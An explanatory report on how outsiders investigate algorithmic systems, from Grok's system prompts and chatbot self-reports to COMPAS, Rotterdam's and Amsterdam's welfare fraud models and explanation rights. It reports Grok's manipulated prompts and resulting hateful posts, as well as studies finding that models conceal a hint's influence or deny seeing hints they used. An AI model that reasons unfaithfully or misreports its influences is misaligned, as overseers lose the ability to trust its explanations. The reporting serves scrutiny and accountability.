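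Public bodies describe their systems in algorithm registers. The Netherlands has a national register, and the UK requires central government departments to publish records in a standard format. An entry typically gives the system's purpose, the responsible office, the kinds of data it uses and the role of staff in the decision. For a welfare fraud score, the entry might confirm that a caseworker reviews every flagged claim, but omit the cut-off and the error rate. Authorities have some reason to withhold details that would help people cheat. They also write the entries themselves, and some systems never get one, so a missing entry doesn't prove that a system doesn't exist. A register is most useful for finding leads, because it gives a reporter the name of a system and an office to ask about it.

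### How much AI companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures what companies disclose about their main AI models. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many uses, including chatbots. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use. The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven sent reports. The researchers compiled reports on six others from public sources, partly with an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

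The average final score was 41. IBM got 95, and xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model, such as its size and architecture, although many developers publish model cards or technical reports. Twelve of the 13 companies published test results on what their models can do, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, so a reader can't tell how far a high test score reflects memorised answers.

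The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025, probably in part because the test became harder. Nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, and all four scored below the average. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part, with 74% of those contacted sending reports in 2024 and 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

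A company earns a point for disclosing something, whether or not anyone can check it. Readers also can't infer much from the total about any one kind of disclosure. xAI scored only 14 overall but earned three of the four points for disclosing how its model should behave, a group of indicators that includes publishing the system prompt.

### What Grok's prompts explained

A system prompt is text that a developer gives a chatbot before the user's messages. It may set the tone, list forbidden topics or describe the available tools. It is the part of a chatbot that comes closest to a mechanism anyone can read. Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight companies and found that only Anthropic and xAI published the prompts for their leading chatbots. Anthropic's published prompts left out the descriptions of the chatbot's tools. They also didn't apply to its API, the channel through which other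 companies' software uses the model.

For other products, researchers sometimes rely on leaked prompts. *AISPA* (2026), an audit of such prompts, checked them by comparing copies of the same product's prompt from several public collections. The copies overlapped heavily, but this could not confirm that a company was still running that version. Copies may also agree because one collection took its text from another.

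The case of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how much a prompt can explain about a system's behavior. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's Igor Babuschkin confirmed the company had removed the instruction and blamed a former OpenAI employee who, he said, had not absorbed xAI's culture. The claim that the instruction shaped Grok's answers was therefore strong, because the wording was public, it matched what Grok did, and the company admitted it. But the account of who added the line, and why, rested on Babuschkin's word alone.

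Much less evidence was available in May, when Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that on May 14 somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the bot that replies to posts on X. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", according to the statement quoted by IT-Online. xAI then began to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. But the published versions contained no trace of the change, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* noted, and xAI did not explain how an unauthorised person could have made it. Neowin reported that xAI did not name the person either.

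Anyone could confirm the behaviour from Grok's posts, and the same topic appearing in unrelated answers suggests an inserted instruction. Only xAI knew the instruction's wording and the motive for it. Around the same time, Grok questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust death toll, and according to The Decoder (2025), xAI had not said whether the same change was responsible.

By July, outsiders could read Grok's published prompt, but if xAI's account is right, the prompt pointed them to the wrong line as the cause of Grok's antisemitic posts that month. The company had recently told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*. It had also added a line saying that Grok "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On July 8 Grok praised Hitler and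 posted antisemitic remarks. The company removed the new language that evening, and at least one observer suggested that this language had caused the posts.

A few days later, xAI instead blamed an update to the code that supplied the bot's instructions, which it said had added old instructions to the prompt for 16 hours. After experiments that included ablations (removing one part at a time to see what changes), the company singled out three lines, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025). The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human". Willison pointed out that the first line was missing from the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI updated the public copy by hand, and Willison suggested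 automating this so that the copy would be updated whenever a prompt changed.

Outsiders suspected a line close in meaning to the one xAI blamed, but a reporter who named it as the cause would have contradicted the company's account without being able to check either version. Anyone with access to the same model could have added the three lines to the published prompt and tested the result. If the replies had turned hateful, the test would have shown that the lines were enough to cause the behaviour, but not that Grok had received them on July 8. Proving that would have required xAI's logs of the full text sent to the model and its records of code changes. xAI also described the update as independent of the language model. That may be true of the fault, but a model with different training might have responded to the same lines with bad jokes rather than hateful replies.

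Some behaviour doesn't come from an instruction. Grok 4, released that month, sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before it answered a controversial question. The Decoder noted that its prompt didn't tell it to do this. xAI said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and then looked up what the company or Musk had said. According to Willison, the company changed the prompt to discourage this and published the change. Outsiders could therefore read the fix, though the tendency had come from somewhere in the model's training.

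### Asking the chatbot

Grok also offered an explanation for its behaviour in July, crediting Musk with removing its "woke filters", according to *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing "woke filters"*. That explanation was poor evidence of what caused the behaviour.

A language model describes itself the same way it produces any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next. It has no log of its own computations, and it usually has no access to the code and filters around it. It can draw on its training data, most of which is older than the model, on its prompt, and on whatever it finds online, which may include unreliable claims about itself. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and answered "MechaHitler", a name it took from a meme about the July incident.

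Developers also train chatbots on human approval, which tends to make them agree with the user. When Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version of Grok 4, told a user that it couldn't show its system prompt, the user asked whether this was because the prompt contained explicit instructions not to reveal it. Grok answered yes. Willison at first reported this as a measure to keep the prompt secret. In later updates to his post, he said a display fault might be the cause, or Grok might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a search. Grok's "yes" couldn't establish the cause, because the user had suggested that answer in the question.

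Chatbots can give useful reports of the text they are given, which is why people sometimes succeed in extracting a prompt. Their reports about the system around them are much less reliable. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) compared the two kinds of claim using Lita, a companion chatbot they had built, which nine colleagues used for about a month. The researchers took seven statements from notes Lita kept about itself, including one that it felt itself changing and growing through its conversations. They asked the participants whether each statement fitted the Lita they had met, and checked the code and logs to see what had happened inside the system.

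Two of Lita's three layers of memory had never combined new observations with old ones as intended, because the code compared entries by splitting them at spaces and the Japanese entries had none. Only one participant agreed with the claim that Lita was changing and growing. But participants rated Lita's understanding of their interests at the midpoint of the scale, although the system had discarded 73.6% of its observations about them. Nine colleagues are far too few to establish how easily a chatbot misleads people, but the evidence of the fault in the code does not depend on the sample. The developers did not find the fault until four months after they had finished the seven statements.

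Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before the final answer, and some products show these steps to users. To test whether the steps disclose what influenced the answer, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B when given the hint, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written steps mention it.

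*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that, in tests of 12 models with six kinds of hint, 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint but only 28.6% of the final answers did. People who read only the answer therefore often miss an influence that the model mentioned in its reasoning. The researchers counted keywords, which is a rough measure because a model may mention a hint only to dismiss it, or without acknowledging that the hint decided the answer.

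Even a model's full written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which models wrote that they saw no hints in a question and then used one anyway. Other researchers have cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably wasn't relying on those steps. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews this work and notes that the results depend on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. Reasoning models did much better than ordinary ones in one comparison, but that comparison covered only one kind of hint. Outsiders therefore can't apply a percentage from one of these papers to another chatbot. They can add the suspected influence themselves and compare the answers with and without it, which is more informative than asking the chatbot for its reasons.

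### Documentation for regulators

The public may never see the fullest written account of a system. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system has to write technical documentation before putting the system on the market, and then keep the documentation up to date. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for welfare benefits, but not social media feeds.

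Annex IV of the Act requires the provider to document the system's purpose, its versions and how it works with other software. The provider must also explain the system's general logic, what the system optimises for, and the main design choices and the reasons for them. The documentation must cover where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it. It must also include signed test reports, accuracy for particular groups of people, foreseeable risks, arrangements for human oversight, and changes over the system's life. If true, this documentation would support many mechanism claims and some purpose claims.

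The provider must keep the documentation for ten years and give it to national authorities on request. Assessment bodies also see it where the Act requires outside approval, and authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain it when their work requires it. Journalists, independent researchers and the people a system affects have no right to read it, though affected people have separate rights to an explanation. The public can read a short description of the system's purpose, data and operating logic in an EU database, but entries for policing, migration and border control go into a closed section.

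The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring and welfare, and from August 2, 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. An amending law that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed both dates, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for Annex III uses now apply from December 2, 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes a 12-month extension for products, so those rules now apply from August 2, 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until the provider significantly changes their design, with a separate deadline for systems that public authorities use.

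Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have had a similar duty since August 2, 2025, although they have until August 2027 for models released before that date. They must document the model's architecture, size, training and data, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office or a national authority on request. Companies that build on the model receive less information, and the public gets a summary of the training content. Developers of the most capable models who sign a voluntary EU code of practice also agree to give the AI Office a report that includes the system prompt. A regulator may therefore see a prompt that the company keeps from everyone else. But if xAI's account of the July incident is right, the three lines that caused the problem were not in the official prompt, so a regulator with a complete copy would not have seen them.

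## Records and models obtained from public authorities

When a public body runs a system, freedom-of-information laws let anyone ask that body for records it holds, including those the developer has not published. The body can usually withhold personal data, trade secrets and some other material. These laws seldom cover private companies, so they are little help in explaining a social media feed, but they can help a great deal with a welfare fraud score or a risk score shown to judges, even if a company built the system.

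Authorities release three kinds of material. The first is records of whom the system scored, what score they got and what happened to them later. The second is documents, including manuals, test reports, lists of inputs and sometimes source code. The third, which only a few authorities have released, is a model that outsiders can run by entering a description of a person to get a score. Reporters need to ask for the trained model specifically, because nobody can work out a person's score from the training code without the numbers the model learned from data.

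Lighthouse Reports (2023), an investigative newsroom, made more than 100 requests in a dozen countries for its series on welfare algorithms, and almost everywhere it had to follow up with correspondence and appeals. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam gave it the model, the code and detailed documents, and officials there released some of the most useful data by accident. Feathers (2023) reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* that most municipalities are less forthcoming than Rotterdam.

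Outsiders need less access to explain simple systems. For two decades, more than a hundred Dutch municipalities scored benefit recipients with the "fraudescorekaart", a spreadsheet and a script. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes how reporters obtained it and reconstructed the calculations. With a scorecard like that, outsiders can see how the score is calculated from the file itself.

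### COMPAS: scores without the formula

COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe (now equivant), predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the American newsroom ProPublica tested it for racial bias without access to its formula. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that the reporters chose Broward County, Florida, partly because the state has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014.

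The reporters kept the 11,757 people the county had assessed before trial and matched them to public criminal records by name and date of birth. They checked 400 cases and found errors in 3.75%. They counted a person as a reoffender if a new offence led to a jail booking within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated any score above 4 as higher risk.

Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants had a higher-risk score, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score. These are claims about the system's behaviour, and making them required only scores and outcomes.

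In equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion of racial bias. It argued that the scores were equally predictive for both races, and ProPublica's own figures largely support this. Among defendants with higher-risk scores, 63% of those who were Black and 59% of those who were white reoffended. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also concluded, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias in COMPAS.

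Both sets of percentages are correct and come from the same counts. In ProPublica's sample, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If a higher-risk score is about equally reliable for two groups, the group that reoffends more often will usually have a larger share of its non-reoffenders wrongly rated higher-risk. Which gap counts as bias is a question of values that seeing the formula would not settle. Both sides also measured reoffending by arrests, which depend partly on where the police look.

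ProPublica published its data, so others could check them. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a data-processing mistake that had left too many reoffenders in the two-year datasets. The mistake inflated the reoffending rates, but not the error rates behind ProPublica's main finding.

### How a wrong assumption about age can look like race

Besides comparing error rates, ProPublica used logistic regression, which estimates how one trait relates to a result while holding other traits constant. Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk score than white defendants of the same gender and age group, after adjusting for criminal record and later reoffending. ProPublica told Northpointe that these other factors could not explain the gap. This comes close to a claim about the score's mechanism, because it suggests that race, or something closely linked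 to it, raises the score.

Holding age constant only works if the analyst has the right idea of how the score depends on age. Suppose a score depends only on age, and is 9 at age 20, 4 at age 30 and 3 at age 40. Group A has one member aged 20 and one aged 40, and group B has two members aged 30. The average age in both groups is 30, so an analyst whose regression assumes that the score falls by the same amount every year will expect both groups to have the same average score. But group A averages 6 and group B averages 4, so the analyst will wrongly attribute the difference of 2 points to group membership.

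Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argue in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* that ProPublica made a mistake of this kind. Their preprint (2018) said that ProPublica assumed a straight line. The published version corrects this. ProPublica had put people into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45) and treated everyone in a band alike.

Age bands can mislead in the same way as a straight line. Rudin and colleagues estimated how the raw score for violent crime, the number behind the 1-to-10 score, falls with age. Higher raw scores mean more risk. On their curve, the lowest possible raw score is about −2.1 for a 19-year-old and −2.8 for a 24-year-old. ProPublica's regression treated both ages as the same because they fell in one band. Black defendants in the Broward data were younger on average than white defendants. If that was also true within the bands, some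 of the effect of being younger would have shown up as an effect of race.

To estimate the curve, Rudin and colleagues looked for the people with the lowest score at each age. In the COMPAS manual's formula for the violence score, only age and age at first arrest can lower the score, while factors such as a history of violence raise it. Someone with no earlier arrests and no other risk factors should therefore have the lowest possible raw score for their age. These lowest scores fell by about 0.2 a year until age 22 and by less than 0.03 a year after 48, whereas they would lie on a straight line if the manual's formula were exact.

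Northpointe's reply largely confirmed this, calling the formula in the manual "clearly informal" and saying that explaining the "appropriate variable transformations" was beyond the manual's scope. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues take this to mean that the company may have used a nonlinear function of age. They object that a reader would naturally take an equation literally. Northpointe also told them that COMPAS counts arrests rather than charges. When they redid part of the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer pattern for criminal history, so even a hostile reply from a developer can improve an outside reconstruction.

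There is strong evidence that ProPublica was wrong about how COMPAS scores depend on age, but weaker evidence that race hardly matters. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from the scores and used several statistical methods to predict what was left, with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error only slightly, for example from 0.573 to 0.562 for the general score. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known. But a small gain in accuracy doesn't rule out a noticeable gap between racial groups' average scores, because scores also vary widely within each group.

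They also had none of the 12 questionnaire items about work and education and none of the 10 about drug use. Some of these answers may differ by race. If so, COMPAS could score Black defendants higher without using race as an input. Northpointe had told ProPublica that the formula included education and employment, but it kept the calculations secret. Outsiders would need the full formula and the defendants' answers to find out how much those answers affect the scores.

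For the same reason, outsiders could not explain an individual score. One man in the Broward data had nine arrests and a charge of attempted murder, yet received the lowest violence score. Rudin and colleagues suspected that some of his information was wrong or missing, but they couldn't check. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, noticed a mistake on the COMPAS form only after the authorities had denied him parole, and he could not show that it had changed his score.

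### Rotterdam: a model that reporters could run

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The consultancy Accenture helped build it. Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED published their investigation of the model in 2023, after almost two years of requests and negotiations.

According to Lighthouse Reports, Rotterdam's first response included the code for training the model, the list of inputs with their relative importance, evaluations of the model's performance and a handbook for data scientists. The city later released descriptions of the inputs and, finally, the trained model. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each input instead. When the reporters looked at the code behind the charts, they found the actual rows of data, without names,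 phone numbers or postcodes. The city said that "this should not have happened".

The model takes 315 inputs about a person, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on appearance. It passes them through 500 decision trees, each of which applies up to nine tests, such as whether the person is a woman. Each tree corrects some of the errors of earlier trees, and the model combines their results into a score between 0 and 1. The city ranked everyone by score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people in an average year.

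The reporters compared groups in two ways. They scored the people in the training data as they were and checked who ranked in the top 10%. They also made two copies of the dataset, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and scored both, so that only gender differed.

The two comparisons can give quite different answers. Women's average score was only 0.01 higher than men's in the original data, but almost 0.02 higher when the reporters changed only gender. Other differences between the men and women, perhaps in their language skills, had hidden part of the effect. Parents were over-represented among the high scorers by a factor of almost 1.7, but making everyone a parent of one child produced a factor of only 1.09. Most of that gap therefore came from things that tend to go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. The Rotterdam reporters could make this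 distinction by running the model, which ProPublica had tried to do with statistics.

Changing one input alone can create impossible people, such as a mother of two who is recorded as childless. The reporters read the city's code and data, found more than 130 rules linking the inputs, and changed linked inputs together. Some of the invented people were still unlikely, such as someone over 60 with a young child. The reporters repeated the tests on artificial data that resembled the real data and got mostly similar results.

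They found that poor Dutch made a person about 2.2 times as likely to be in the high-risk group as good Dutch did. Being young raised the score more than any other trait they describe. They also built profiles that combined several traits. When they gave everyone in the data the traits of a migrant mother, more than 26% fell in the high-risk group, over five times the share for the profile of a single Dutch man.

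The training data help explain why the results for young people are unreliable. Only 52 people in the data were under 27, whereas a representative sample would have had about 880. The model therefore learned to score young people from very few examples, even though age was its most important input. The city had also drawn many of its examples from anonymous tips and investigations of particular groups, so the model may have learned which kinds of people officials had suspected in the past.

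Rotterdam's documents supplied facts that testing the model could not have revealed. An internal evaluation found the model only 50% better than random selection. Random checks found violations in about 21% of cases, so the model's rate would be roughly 32%. That is poor, but better than "essentially random guessing", which is how Margaret Mitchell described the model's accuracy curve when the reporters showed it to her. The code also contained a test for whether the model selected some groups too often, but the city confirmed that it had never used it.

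Even with all this material, the reporters could not say how often the model was wrong about women compared with men, because their data did not identify who had broken the rules. The reporters could show that being a woman raised the score, but not whether women had broken the rules more often.

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests. It had changed the choice of inputs four times before it stopped using the model in 2021, and now considered the language inputs an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. According to a WIRED story republished by the Pulitzer Center, the city paused the model after government-backed auditors warned about biased results and found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them.

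### Amsterdam: a city that ran the reporters' tests

Amsterdam wanted to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to do a job that caseworkers did, picking out welfare applications that needed investigation. When Lighthouse Reports asked for the code and documents in early 2023, the city provided them at once, although it was still developing the model. Lighthouse investigated the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

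Amsterdam's Smart Check considers 15 characteristics, such as a welfare applicant's assets and previous benefits, and leaves out gender, nationality and age. It uses an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate curve for most or all of its inputs and adds up the results, so a reader can see how much each input contributes. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city shared several versions of the model and the reporters used them to score a hypothetical applicant.

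The reporters also needed to know which flagged applications actually had problems, information that was missing in Rotterdam. European data protection law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so the reporters designed tests, and the city ran them on the real data and returned the totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that the reporters had to trust the city to some extent, since it could have supplied false numbers. They saw no sign of that, and the totals largely matched the city's internal reports. However, the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

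Before the model affected anyone, the city tested it on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had investigators check the ones it flagged. How the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants compared depended greatly on the measure used.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
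| Flagged applicants with nothing to investigate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last, much as ProPublica and Northpointe had drawn opposite conclusions from the same table. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Nationality was not an input, so the bias must have come through characteristics that differ between the groups, or through the past decisions the model learned from.

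The city then retrained the model, giving less weight to past non-Western applicants whose applications had needed investigation and more weight to those whose applications had been fine. It did the reverse for Western applicants. This removed most of the gap between the two groups on the earlier applications.

In 2023 the city let the retrained model screen real applications for a few months, and the bias reversed. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch applicants, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people for investigation, although the city had wanted fewer, and the investigations were barely more likely to find a problem than before. In November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the project.

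A more favorable project overview on openresearch.amsterdam, a site for research about the city, reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so there were no caseworker decisions from the same months to compare it with. This makes the city's claim of an improvement hard to check and also weakens any exact claim that the model did worse than caseworkers.

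The reporters could explain the extra investigations. More than half the cases in the training data had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people, so the cut-off was probably too low. The city could have raised it. But neither the city nor the reporters could fully explain why the bias had reversed. The applicants may have changed, investigators may have judged cases differently, or a short pilot may have produced an unlucky sample. Telling these explanations apart would probably require records of individual applications.

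### What the three cases could establish

| Claim | COMPAS | Rotterdam | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Strong on error rates in one county | Strong on who got high scores, with no error rates by group | Strong on error rates, if the city's totals are right |
| Mechanism | Weak, because the formula and many inputs were secret | Strong for the effect of each input on the score | Strong for how the model scores, weak for why the bias reversed |
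| Local explanation | Not possible | Possible for invented people, and for real people whose data are available | The same as in Rotterdam |
| Purpose | Little evidence | Some, from documents and officials | Strong, from written aims and interviews |

The Rotterdam reporters had the model itself but could not compare error rates for any group because they lacked data on outcomes. ProPublica, using only scores and court records, could compare error rates by race.

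Amsterdam provided the best evidence of purpose because it wrote down its aims before the pilot. It wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, no bias against vulnerable groups and better results than caseworkers achieved. It also projected savings of €2.4 million a year. Its failure to meet the aims does not show that they were insincere. The Participation Council, a committee that includes benefit recipients, objected to the project, arguing that using an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

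A model is also only one part of a deployed system. Rotterdam chose people for investigation through random samples and themed checks as well as the model, so a person's high score does not prove that the model caused their investigation. Feathers wrote that the city had used the algorithm to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people, but according to Lighthouse Reports, the city used it to choose about 1,000 people a year for investigation, some of whom then lost benefits. Rudin and colleagues noted that officials in Broward County were using a score designed for parole to decide whom to release before trial, which nobody could have learned from the formula.

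### Reasons for refusing, and ways around them

Officials often argue that people will cheat if they know how a fraud score works. This concern is reasonable for inputs that people report themselves, such as the answers to some COMPAS questions, but much less convincing for age, which nobody can change and which was the most important input in Rotterdam's model. Reporters can also ask for a version no longer in use. Rotterdam released a model it had stopped using, but would not share details of the replacement it was developing.

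Privacy is a stronger objection, because a few dozen facts can identify a person even without a name. Lighthouse Reports consulted privacy experts and media lawyers before using the data Rotterdam had accidentally released, and relied on the exemptions for journalism in European law. It restricted access to the data, planned to delete them after publication and gave other researchers artificial data so they could repeat the tests. Amsterdam's arrangement avoids most of the risk because the records never leave the city, but outsiders have to trust the city to run the tests properly. Florida's criminal records were already public. Rudin and colleagues printed real names in their preprint and replaced them in the published version.

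Companies also claim that their formulas are trade secrets, and courts have sometimes accepted this even when the score affects a prison sentence. Reporters may be able to get records from the company's customer instead. ProPublica got Northpointe's scores from the sheriff's office, without the company's help. Northpointe says that every agency using its tools has full access to the scoring logic, so the county may have had that too, although its contract may have required secrecy. Reporters can therefore ask for the contract first. An authority can avoid such a restriction by insisting on the right to publish before it buys a system. According to Rudin and colleagues, by 2020 Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent, which would let defendants read the formula while stopping competitors from using it.

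## Explanations owed to the people affected

The people a system scores have legal rights that reporters lack, and these rights also apply to private companies. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets anyone ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. If a computer alone made an important decision about them, they can also ask how it reached that decision. The UK kept similar rules when it left the EU. A reporter can't make these requests about a stranger, but can ask people to share the answers they get.

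### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, known in court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment, and the agency went to court, claiming a trade secret. It had told CK only that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also showed very good credit, which contradicted the assessment that led to the refusal.

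CK won in 2019, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had already told her enough. A Vienna court then asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, what the law requires, and it answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. The explanation has to be concise and in plain language, and a company must give one even if its system is complicated.

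A formula does not meet this standard, nor does a detailed description of every step, because most people could not follow either. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the agency to disclose the formula and CK's value for each factor. But the right exists mainly so that people can respond to a decision and contest it, and few could do that with an equation. The EU court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much different data would have changed the result.

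Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had lived at her address for three more years. If the lender has the wrong moving date, she can now correct it. She still doesn't know how much her income counted, and many different formulas would produce the same explanation. The explanation is local, meaning it covers only her case, and she can't verify it from that case alone. A reporter who collected such explanations from 200 refused applicants could see which factors recurred, and for which applicants.

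The right to an explanation covers only decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, so it probably doesn't extend to the order of posts in a feed. An organisation can also avoid the duty to explain by saying that a member of staff made the decision. The EU court made this harder in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a score itself counts as the decision if the company that receives it relies on it heavily. But a welfare office could still argue that people make its decisions if caseworkers investigate each flagged claim.

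### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act narrows the gap further by covering decisions even when a person made the final call. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of most kinds of high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring tools. According to RGPD's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for an explanation of the main elements of the decision and the AI system's role in it. A rejected job applicant could learn whether a recruiter had read the application or only looked at a ranking, which an explanation of the model alone would leave out.

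The consumer group BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, predicts that the article will have limited practical impact, because the GDPR already provides an equivalent right and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. The limit to high-risk systems seems the stronger reason, since the GDPR right doesn't cover most decisions in which a person takes a real part.

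It is unclear when people can first use Article 86. When the European Union postponed the Act's high-risk rules, it delayed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, as the European Commission's *Article 86* shows, so on a plain reading it has applied since August 2, 2026. But the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, so a company could argue that it has no such systems until those rules start to apply in December 2027. The amending law does not settle whether that argument is correct.

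The Act's exemption for older systems could also keep an unchanged hiring tool outside Article 86 for years. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on August 2, 2030.

### Teachers who could not check their scores

Even a clear explanation doesn't let a person check the arithmetic, and teachers in Houston, Texas, went to court because they couldn't. From 2011 to 2015 the school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system owned by the software company SAS. The system compared the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the statewide average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A teacher who scored below −2 got the lowest rating. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas noted in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) that scores of −2.01 and −1.99 would lead to different ratings,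 although the difference between them is meaningless.

The ratings had serious consequences. Student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal for most of the period, and the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It missed that target by a wide margin, but 20% to 25% of those teachers still left in each of three school years.

Teachers received a general description of the method, a list of the students linked to them and the share of each student's teaching that counted as theirs. The district admitted that teachers could not reproduce their scores from this information, and it did not check the scores itself. The teachers' expert witness had far more access to the code than any teacher but couldn't reproduce the scores either. According to the expert, nobody could check a score without SAS's equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions.

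A teacher would have needed the data behind every score in the district as well as the code, because each score depends on how other teachers' students did. One wrong score could therefore change every other score. The district told teachers that it would not recalculate an individual score, because it would have to pay for the whole analysis again and because everyone else's results might change.

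The Houston judge, Stephen Smith, compared the teachers to two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over a drug test after the laboratory destroyed their urine samples. An appeals court had ruled in 1982 that the controllers were entitled to have the samples tested for themselves. Smith held that the teachers were likewise entitled to test their scores, and that without a way to do so they might lose their jobs by mistake. His ruling let their claim that the procedure was unfair go to trial.

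Smith dismissed the teachers' other claims, including that it was irrational to judge them this way. One of their own experts had agreed that the scores were related to teachers' effect on test results, and the US Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". Smith therefore never decided whether EVAAS measured good teaching. The successful claim concerned only whether SAS had applied its own method correctly and to the right data.

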